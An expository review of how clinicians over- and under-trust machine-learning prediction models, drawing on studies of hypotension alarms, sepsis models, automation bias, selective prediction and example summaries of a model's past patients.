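# Using patient examples to calibrate clinicians' trust in machine-learning models

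## What it means to trust a clinical model the right amount

A clinical prediction model is software that uses measurements from a patient's record to estimate the likelihood of an event such as an infection, a cardiac arrest or a fall in blood pressure. Most developers now use machine learning, which means they fit the software to the records of thousands of past patients instead of writing its rules by hand. A doctor or nurse decides what to do about the estimate, and has to know when to follow the model and when to overrule it. Researchers call getting this judgement right "trust calibration". To help with it, they have proposed showing clinicians a small, chosen set of past patients, with what the model predicted for each and what then happened.

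A doctor in an intensive care unit has a patient who had abdominal surgery two days ago and is still on a sedative. The patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) is 72 millimetres of mercury. Clinicians commonly define hypotension as a pressure below 65, because the risk of organ damage rises there. The monitor forecasts that the pressure will drop below 65 within fifteen minutes. The doctor can start a drug to raise it, give fluid, look for a bleed, or wait and check again shortly. Both unnecessary and late treatment can harm the patient, so her choice depends on how much she trusts the forecast for this patient.

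### What the forecast is made of

Koebe, Saibel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards actionable hypotension prediction*, describe a model similar to the one on her monitor. Every fifteen minutes, it estimates the probability that staff will start a catecholamine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels or strengthens the heartbeat, in the next fifteen minutes. It uses summaries of the last two hours of pressure readings, such as the mean, lowest value and slope, together with age, build, chronic illnesses and the kinds of drug the patient is receiving. *Pharmacokinetic State Space Models for Unbiased Prediction of Haemodynamic Collapse* (2026) surveys operating-theatre models that instead use the raw pressure wave from an arterial line and produce either a yes-or-no risk or a full predicted pressure curve.

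Someone has to choose a model's decision threshold, the probability or score at which the monitor alerts the staff. The manufacturer of the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial model that gives a score from 1 to 100, recommends 85. In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds of 85 and 75 on 1,243 hours of recordings from 40 intensive-care patients on dialysis. Lowering the threshold from 85 to 75 cut the number of unstable moments that came without any alarm from 116 to 70, but raised the number of false alarms from 29,814 to 38,216 (the counts are so large because the index refreshes every 20 seconds).

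How long the score must stay high before an alert sounds also matters. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025), a study of 91 surgical patients, 31% of alerts were followed by hypotension when the index only had to reach 85, and 56% when it had to stay there for 40 seconds. There is no single correct setting, and a team that worries about missing hypotension will set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, a trial in women in labour, used a threshold of 75 after an earlier trial in 214 surgical patients had failed to reduce hypotension.

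### Why one accuracy figure does not settle it

A doctor can do very little with a vendor's statement that a model is 80% accurate. Monard and colleagues ran a second analysis that counted only new alarms and new episodes of instability, each after an event-free hour. They found 33 correct alarms, 114 false alarms, 141 episodes with no new alarm beforehand and 993 periods with neither, for an accuracy of 80%. A monitor that never sounded would have scored 86%, because most periods had no new episode. A doctor responding to an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, which was 22%.

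More refined statistics have the same weakness. The usual one, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen moment before an event higher than a randomly chosen moment not followed by one. It reached 0.89 in the dialysis patients. Koebe and colleagues' model reached 0.82, but at a threshold low enough to catch 80% of treatment starts, only 0.43% of its flags were correct, about one in 230. Staff started a drug in just 0.2% of the fifteen-minute windows, and when an event is that rare, even a good ranking produces mostly false flags.

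All these figures are also averages over patients. The image classifier in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) was right 80% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on ships and 50% on aeroplanes. A user who expected 80% accuracy on every image would trust it too little on ships and too much on aeroplanes. The differences between patients may be smaller. Koebe's model did slightly better than its average in men, in patients under 53 and mostly in those without chronic illness or other current drugs, so it probably does a little worse for the doctor's sedated patient.

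A correct alarm may also add no new information. The index is supposed to forecast when pressure will fall below a threshold, but in the dialysis recordings the mean pressure at the moment of a correct alarm was already below it, at 63.4. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* attributes this to the way the developers selected their training data, which made current pressure the dominant predictor. A doctor could trust such an alarm completely and learn only what the pressure display already showed.

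### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for describing doctors' trust in models comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See. It includes cases of people trusting machines too much. For example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when its navigation system failed. It also includes cases of people trusting machines too little, such as paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit. The review's central distinction is between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. People's beliefs about a machine affect how much they trust it, and their trust affects whether they intend to rely on it, though they may not act on that intention.

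Trust in a clinical model is the clinician's expectation that its output will be right for a given kind of patient. Reliance is whether she follows the output, adjusts to it or overrules it. Her trust and reliance often don't match. She may trust a forecast but be too busy with another patient to act on it, or doubt it and treat anyway because the patient looks grey. Reliance also depends on her confidence in her own skill. Lee and See report that operators with high confidence in their own skill and little trust in the machine tend to go back to manual control. There are also degrees of reliance between obeying a forecast and dismissing it. The clinicians in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, for example, saw value in a forecast as a prompt to look for the cause of a decline.

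Calibrating trust means matching it to how often the model is right for each kind of patient. Over-trust is expecting more of a model than its record warrants, and under-trust is expecting less. Distinguishing between kinds of patient reflects two further qualities that Lee and See ask of trust. It should have resolution, so that large differences in the machine's ability produce large differences in trust. It should also be specific, attaching to particular functions and circumstances rather than to the system as a whole. A nurse interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* said, "I only trust AI 50%," and described reasoning through every case independently. That practice is prudent, but the stated trust has no resolution because it applies the same discount to patients the model handles well and those it handles badly.

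### Sound probabilities and a clinician who ignores them

Statisticians use the word calibration for something else. Model calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the patients for whom the model puts out 20%, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event. It is a property of the model, and nobody needs to ask a clinician anything in order to measure it. Koebe and colleagues adjusted their model's raw scores to fit the event rates in a separate set of patients, and the average gap that remained was below 0.0001. (This is less impressive than it looks. With an event rate of 0.2%, a model that put out 0.2% for everybody would also show almost no gap.)

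Suppose a doctor uses a well-calibrated model. In one week it gives five of her patients a 20% risk of deteriorating, and all five stay stable. The chance of this is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so it is consistent with the model being right. But she concludes that the model raises false alarms. Because she now trusts it too little, she doesn't check on a sixth patient when it gives the same 20% risk.

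A doctor can trust even a badly calibrated model the right amount by learning to correct for its errors. If a model predicts 40% whenever the true rate is 20%, for example, the doctor can learn to halve its predictions. People do seem able to learn such corrections. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant error did, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

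### Four outcomes, and why more trust is the wrong goal

Once a threshold has turned the probability into an alarm, her decision ends in one of four ways.

| | The clinician follows | The clinician overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | The pressure was about to fall and she treats in time | Under-reliance: she dismisses the alarm and the pressure falls |
| **Model wrong** | Over-reliance: she gives a drug to a patient who would have stayed stable | She leaves a stable patient alone |

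Both kinds of error occur in practice. Of the 57 studies in the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten describe over-reliance or related biases, and others describe clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error. Clinicians can also over-rely on a model when it raises no alarm, taking this as reassurance while the patient's blood pressure falls. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this "AI omission trust" and argue that it rarely comes to light because incident records show only that a clinician missed something. The idea is still a proposal with no experimental support, but such trust could easily develop. At the threshold Koebe's team used, the absence of an alarm was correct 99.95% of the time, yet up to one in five treatment starts would have come without an alarm.

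Karraz and Shahin, who reviewed 52 publications on clinical decision support, complain that this literature assumes more trust is better. When clinicians reject a model and patients do badly, researchers focus on raising trust, but when clinicians accept a model and errors follow, researchers focus on the algorithm's accuracy. They rarely study the two failures together. Lee and See had made the same point to designers 22 years earlier: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

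Across all the dialysis recordings, about 55 of every 100 alarms came true. A clinician who follows every alarm is therefore right about 55 times in 100, one who overrules every alarm is right about 45 times, and one who follows a random half is right about 50 times. If she only changes how much she trusts alarms in general, she will stay between 45 and 55. To do better, she has to distinguish reliable alarms from unreliable ones by knowing for which patients and in what circumstances the forecast tends to hold. This calculation counts all errors equally, which is a simplification. Where a missed fall does far more harm than a needless check, following every alarm may be sensible even if most are false.

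A rise in trust does not by itself show that people trust a model the right amount. Warmsley and colleagues compared two versions of their image classifier, both 80% accurate. In a first round with eight participants, they found about 34% higher trust in the version with the better confidence estimates. They present this as a success, and it may well have been one, since that version's requests for help lined up better with its mistakes, but only their separate measures of over- and under-reliance can show whether it was.

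### Who decides what "right" is

Some researchers question whether there is a right amount of trust to aim for. Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, reviewed 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI and found several competing definitions of trust. Thirty of the papers treat trust as a result of system properties such as explainability, and only 11 mention over-trust and under-trust. The reviewers object that these two notions imply a universal standard without settling who sets it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that trust calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable reference point and a fixed list of options, and that many real decisions have none of these.

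A blood-pressure forecast meets those conditions better than most clinical predictions, since anyone can check afterwards whether the pressure fell below 65. But if the doctor treats and the pressure holds, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. Rellum and colleagues excluded alerts where treatment had intervened, to keep the comparison fair. Koebe's model predicts what staff will do, so it counts as right whenever it matches their habits, good or bad. Even a forecast that deserves full trust does not show whether the patient needs fluid, a drug or a surgeon. Trust in this kind of model can still be calibrated despite the objection, but a hospital has to state which outcome counts as right, within what time and at what threshold, before it can call anyone's trust too high or too low.

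### Explaining one forecast and explaining a model

Lee and See advised designers to show people how the automation has performed in the past and how that performance depends on the situation. Most software for explaining models instead describes how the model behaves, either for a single prediction (a local explanation) or over many patients (a global explanation). SHAP, a common method, assigns each input a share of the output. For a single prediction, a doctor might see that tonight's probability is high because the patient's pressure has been falling for forty minutes and the patient is on a sedative. When Koebe's team looked at SHAP shares across their whole dataset, recent pressure, its trend, and current treatment with sedatives and electrolytes had the largest shares. Neither kind of explanation shows what happened to the patients. A local explanation can accurately describe how the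 model produced a forecast that turns out wrong, and Karraz and Shahin cite evidence that some explanations make trust calibration worse by creating false confidence.

An example summary is a small set of patient examples chosen to show how a model behaves. Each example is one past patient, or one stretch of a patient's record, with the model's prediction and the outcome. Although the set consists of single cases, it is a global explanation, because the clinician is meant to infer from it where the model does well and where it does badly. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) propose a method for picking such sets and liken the sets to an executive summary.

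Clinicians may value evidence of this sort. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* reports on 40 interviews about an algorithm that predicts survival with an implanted heart pump. The physicians and patients interviewed cared mostly about the accuracy of the estimates and the relevance of the training data, and less about the computation itself. But examples carry a risk that averages don't. Lee and See point out that vivid, specific instances sway people more than abstract figures do, and that a machine's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust in it. If a doctor sees six examples, one memorable failure could distort their judgement of the model more than the other five correct it.

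Eini Porat and colleagues showed example summaries of a heart-rate model to three intensive-care clinicians, who suggested ways to use them. A summary could introduce a model to staff and help them calibrate their trust. It could also help a unit choose between models by showing where each performs well or poorly. In two of the interviews, clinicians suggested a use at shift handover, when the incoming team would see notable stretches of a patient's vital signs from the last shift. These highlights would not be an example summary, because they describe the patient rather than the model. The three interviews show only that clinicians can imagine these uses. All three clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, even one made of randomly picked examples.

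## How clinicians over-trust and under-trust models

Most researchers who study clinicians' trust in a model ask them about it. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied mainly on questionnaires and rating scales. But clinicians can give sensible ratings and still follow bad advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores than correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and they rejected about one in six of the correct ones. Researchers have to record what clinicians do with a model's output to find out whether they follow it at the right times.

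### Recording the answer before and after

In a common type of experiment, a clinician reads a case and commits to an answer, then sees the model's output and gives a final answer. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can tell whether she was right at first, whether the model was right, and whether she changed her mind.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed scoring such experiments using only the decisions where either the clinician's initial answer or the model's is right, but not both. When the clinician is wrong at first and the model is right, "relative AI reliance" is the share of decisions in which she switches to the correct answer. When she is right at first and the model is wrong, "relative self-reliance" is the share in which she keeps her answer. A clinician who relied on the model perfectly would score 100% on both. Any shortfall in the first is under-reliance,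 and any shortfall in the second is over-reliance.

Suppose a doctor makes 200 yes-or-no decisions about whether a patient's blood pressure will fall, first alone and then with a model.

| Her first answer | Model's output | Decisions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
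| Total | | 200 | 150 | 170 |

She switches in 28 of the 40 decisions where the model could correct her, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. She also switches in 8 of the 20 decisions where she was right and the model was wrong, so her relative self-reliance is 60% and her over-reliance is 40%. Her accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, a net gain of 20 correct decisions, but she makes 8 new errors on patients she would have judged correctly without the model.

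A colleague with the same first answers who copied the model every time would also end with 170 correct decisions. She would gain all 40 available corrections and lose all 20 correct answers that the model contradicts. She would be as accurate as the first doctor, who exercises some judgement, without exercising any herself. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would reach 190.

The net gain also depends on how well the model works where she uses it. Suppose she moves to a hospital where the model can correct her only 20 times in 200 and contradicts her correct answer 40 times. If her rates stay the same, she gains 14 correct decisions and loses 16, so the model makes her slightly worse.

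Few published studies let readers count the new errors clinicians make when they use a model. Of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 report favourable results, and the diagnostic studies most often used accuracy as their main measure. Accuracy improves whenever a model prevents more errors than it introduces, so readers cannot tell from the improvement how many new errors there were.

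The before-and-after method also has a drawback, because a doctor who has just committed to an answer may defend it more strongly than one who sees the model's forecast first, as doctors do on most wards. Some researchers therefore show the forecast from the start and either compare clinicians who see it with those who don't, or plant errors in it and observe how clinicians respond.

### Following a model that is wrong

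Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a clinician can also check an output carefully and still accept it when it is wrong.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in *JAMA* in which hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from a model. The researchers deliberately biased the model's predictions in some of each clinician's cases. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy, and explaining the predictions did not significantly reduce this loss. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the result depends little on how good models were at the time.

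That trial left open whether clinicians would correct themselves once they saw how patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and learned whether the patient had recovered.

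In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled "high" or "low", so the labels were no help in deciding whom to treat. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "high" and only 56% of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

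The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would recover, because more of the "high" patients received a drug that worked. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recoveries among only the treated patients in each group, a tally most people don't keep in their heads. On average, about 19 of 27 treated "high" patients and 12 of 17 treated "low" patients would recover, or roughly 70% in both groups.

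This explanation does not account for the second experiment, in which another 118 physicians used an ineffective drug. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so recovery rates did not depend on whom the physicians treated. They still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "high" group and 47 for the "low" group, when the correct rating was zero for both. A physician who treats many patients and sees most of them recover can easily credit the drug. These physicians had seen about twice as many treated recoveries in the "high" group.

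In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable the classification had been and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how closely the physicians followed the labels, so a hospital would have learned little from such questions about who was over-relying.

The experiments were artificial in that the physicians had no history, examination or test results to compare with the label, and no reason to think it hadn't been validated. They were sensible to believe it at first, but they failed to revise that belief. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers without describing the classification as AI-based, so people may respond this way to any official-looking label.

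Even so, the result suggests that showing clinicians a series of cases with their outcomes is not enough on its own to calibrate their trust. These physicians saw 60 patients, each with a label and an outcome, and most of the physicians did not learn that the labels were wrong. An example summary differs because someone chooses the patients and can show the clinician the informative comparison.

Clinicians may also follow a model before checking how good it is. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. A simulated clinical trial always showed longer survival with one of the treatments. A simulated model predicted survival for the individual patient, and for some versions it predicted no such benefit.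 When the trial and the model disagreed, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model supported, often before reading how its developers had trained or tested it. After reading that information, they rated the model as more reliable, but they were largely unable to describe how it had been validated.

It is hard to say how many of these physicians made a mistake. In eight of the 12 versions, the patient was too frail to have qualified for the trial, which is a fair reason to look for other evidence. But in four of those eight, the model's training data contained no similar patients either. A physician who changed treatment without checking could not have known whether the training data included patients like hers.

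### Catching advice that is plainly unsafe

Physicians did much better in an experiment where the errors were large and they had plenty of other evidence. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite at Imperial College. Each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the bedside nurse. They chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI, and then chose again. The recommendation was safe for four patients, but for the other two the researchers had made it an extreme overdose or underdose.

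The researchers asked each physician whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The experiment shows that experienced staff can resist bad advice, but that they also turn down a good deal of sound advice. Some of the 44 refusals of safe recommendations may have been reasonable, since there is no agreed correct dose in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely for the same patient.

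The gaze recordings partly show how physicians caught the errors. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations against 700. They did not look more at the AI's explanation, and they did not significantly increase their attention to the chart, the monitor or the patient. They seem to have recognised that the dose was wrong without investigating why. Many asked colleagues for a second opinion instead, with requests rising from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. If those requests count as catches, the physicians caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

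Other people can also persuade clinicians to reverse a correct refusal. For one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, initially refused the unsafe dose but then agreed to it.

The intensive-care physicians could compare each recommendation with a dose they had already worked out, and the unsafe recommendations were far from it. The physicians in the label experiments had nothing to compare the label with. Doctors can partly check a forecast that a patient's blood pressure will fall within fifteen minutes by looking at the patient and the trend on the monitor. But a wrong forecast rarely looks as absurd as a tenfold overdose, so doctors most need help with errors that look plausible.

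Experience offers clinicians some protection against bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the bad advice noticeably more. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review of the wider literature, found that clinicians' performance dropped substantially when recommendations were wrong, and that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

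### Overruling a model that is right

When clinicians ignore a correct output, patients lose its benefit, and the losses can be large when the model is good. Under-reliance still causes less alarm than over-reliance, perhaps because a clinician who ignores a correct output does no worse than they would without the model.

In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) built a model that recognises eye diseases from retinal photographs and tested it with 33 ophthalmologists, from trainees to experts. Each ophthalmologist diagnosed 154 photographs alone, then saw the model's five most likely diagnoses and the visible lesions it had identified, and gave a final answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%.

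When the model's top diagnosis conflicted with their own, trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Unlike Schemmer's rates, these combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so on their own they cannot show whether the trainees switched too readily or the experts too rarely. But the trainees' accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, and every group finished between 72% and 76%. The experts started ahead and finished about level with the others, so they probably missed some correct diagnoses by not switching more often.

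Guo and colleagues also report how often changing or keeping an answer turned out well, which allows a rough estimate of Schemmer's rates for all 33 ophthalmologists together. In about 1,590 of the 5,082 readings, the ophthalmologist was wrong at first and could have corrected the diagnosis. They did so in about 830, or 52%. In about 210 readings, they were right at first and the model's suggestions could have misled them. They gave up the correct answer in about 75 of these, or 35%. (The estimate is rough because the model offered five diagnoses at a time, and an ophthalmologist could also reach the correct one without its help.)

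These ophthalmologists therefore missed about 75 correct diagnoses through over-reliance and about 760 through under-reliance. The difference arises mainly because, when they and the model disagreed, the model was right far more often than they were. The balance could easily reverse with a weaker model or with patients for whom the model performs badly. A hospital that had heard only about automation bias might have urged these ophthalmologists to be more sceptical, which would have been the wrong advice for most of their disagreements with this model.

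*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* suggests that experienced clinicians' lower trust in models may be appropriate for them as a group, because they usually perform better unaided and have less to gain from assistance. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that experts should trust models more and trainees should trust them less.

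One known cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperforms human judgement. Hussain and colleagues note that most of the evidence for it comes from outside medicine or from settings with a single source of advice. Algorithm aversion adds to the risk that one memorable failure in an example summary will outweigh the successes.

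### Not looking at the output at all

Clinicians also lose the benefit of a correct output if they never open it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, reports a four-week pilot in a busy emergency department. The system, SHAKED, combines several large language models (software that generates text) and offers doctors suggestions about their patients, unlike a tool that forecasts blood pressure. One unit of the department had access to SHAKED while a parallel unit worked as usual, and the pilot included 1,138 patients across both units.

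*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) found that the share of doctors using an emergency department AI system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Doctors also used the tool less as a shift went on, with the odds of opening it falling by 28% for each additional hour on duty. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but crowding, a backlog of unfinished work or less need for help could also explain it. The odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors saved it for occasions when they thought it was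 worth the effort.

These figures measure whether doctors opened the tool, not whether they overruled it, and there is no sign that the doctors had stopped believing its suggestions. They may have trusted it fully but not had time to use it. This limits what any method of trust calibration can achieve. Patient examples might teach a doctor when a forecast is reliable, but they will not help if she has to open another window at the end of a long shift to see the forecast. They will not help either if staff have to find time to study them on duty.

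### Hiding the outputs most likely to be wrong

Selective prediction is a seemingly simple remedy for over-reliance. The software shows its output for most cases but withholds it when it is likely to do harm, leaving the clinician to decide alone. Developers have mostly tested this by simulation. They combine clinicians' unaided answers on the withheld cases with model-assisted answers on the rest, then calculate the overall accuracy. This method assumes that clinicians who know an output has been withheld will decide exactly as they would without the software.

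In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment, so clinicians had to make three decisions for every case. The model scored each cause from 0 to 100.

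Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the model's predictions was potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see a version that replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model "defers to you". Before starting, the second group had to confirm that they understood this message to mean that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

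For the conditions where the model's prediction was potentially harmful, the results were as follows.

| | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions made both unnecessary and missed treatment more common. Withholding those predictions brought the rate of unnecessary treatment back to what it had been without a model. But the rate of missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and 11 percentage points higher than when they worked without a model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

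The test favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The software therefore withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A hospital's software would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones. Even in this test, withholding predictions did not fully restore clinicians' unaided performance. Their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% unaided, though the difference was not statistically significant.

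Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a doctor may treat only the heart failure. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to experimental evidence for Karraz and Shahin's idea that clinicians take the absence of output from a model as reassurance.

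Familiarity with decision-support tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the model's prediction was withheld than when there was no model. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher. This difference was not tested for statistical significance, and the experienced group was also older and included a higher proportion of physicians, so something other than experience may explain it. Still, the result is consistent with clinicians being able to learn how much weight to give a model's predictions and how to interpret withheld ones.

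### What a remedy has to achieve

The example of the doctor with 200 decisions shows why general advice is not enough. Suppose her hospital notices the 8 new errors and warns staff that the model makes mistakes, and she becomes half as willing to switch when it disagrees with her. She now makes 4 new errors instead of 8, but she corrects only 14 of her own mistakes instead of 28, so her net gain falls from 20 to 10. If the hospital instead urges her to trust the model and she switches in 90% of all disagreements, she corrects 36 mistakes and makes 18 new ones, for a net gain of 18. Both campaigns reduce her net gain because they change how often she switches regardless of whether the model is right.

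A useful remedy has to make her follow the model less often when it is wrong without making her use it less when it is right. If she still made her 28 corrections but gave up only 2 correct answers instead of 8, her net gain would rise to 26. To do that, she would need to know which kinds of patient the model tends to get wrong, as with the dialysis alarms.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang (2026) reports a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Telling them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, which Wang takes as a sign that people learn how much to rely on a system more from seeing its record than from explanations.

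The finding supports showing clinicians a model's record on particular kinds of patient, but it is not a test of example summaries. A record matched to the current case gives clinicians the relevant history when they are making the decision. A clinician who studied six example patients last month has to remember them, notice that a new patient resembles one, and judge whether the resemblance matters.

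## Finding where a model succeeds and fails on local patients

To show clinicians which patients a model gets wrong, a hospital first has to find those patients. Analysts run the model on local data that wasn't used to train it, record what happened to each patient, and sort the predictions into correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct non-alarms. The sorting depends on what the hospital counts as a success and how reliable its outcome records are.

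### Running the model silently

Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals, tested a sepsis model this way before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the model on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023 and ran it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. They tested it on new visits because a model usually does better on the patients it was trained on. Every 15 minutes, the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. The record system stored the scores but did not show them to clinicians, so the scores could not change anyone's treatment. The team also read 35 patient records to check that its database queries identified sepsis correctly.

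An earlier version of the same model shows why a hospital needs its own figures. The vendor, Epic Systems, reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

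In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. The fall to 0.63 therefore doesn't prove that Michigan's patients were unusual.

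Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that patients and hospitals matter in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version of the model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each. Each health system had already tuned the model to its own past patients.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | Share of alerts that are correct |
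|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients. The researchers think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complicated. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the model's first version, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses.

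An analysis can also leave some patients out of the sorting. The second version is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients whose sepsis began in that hour with no blood count available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis patients. A clinician would call these patients missed, and analysts should at least keep them in a separate group.

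Analysts also have to decide how soon the event must follow an alert for the alert to count as a success. At Michigan, staff would have to respond to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay, 35 to find one who developed it within 12 hours, and 69 to find one within 4 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticizes many studies for using only one score per patient, such as the highest of the stay, which hides the effect of this choice.

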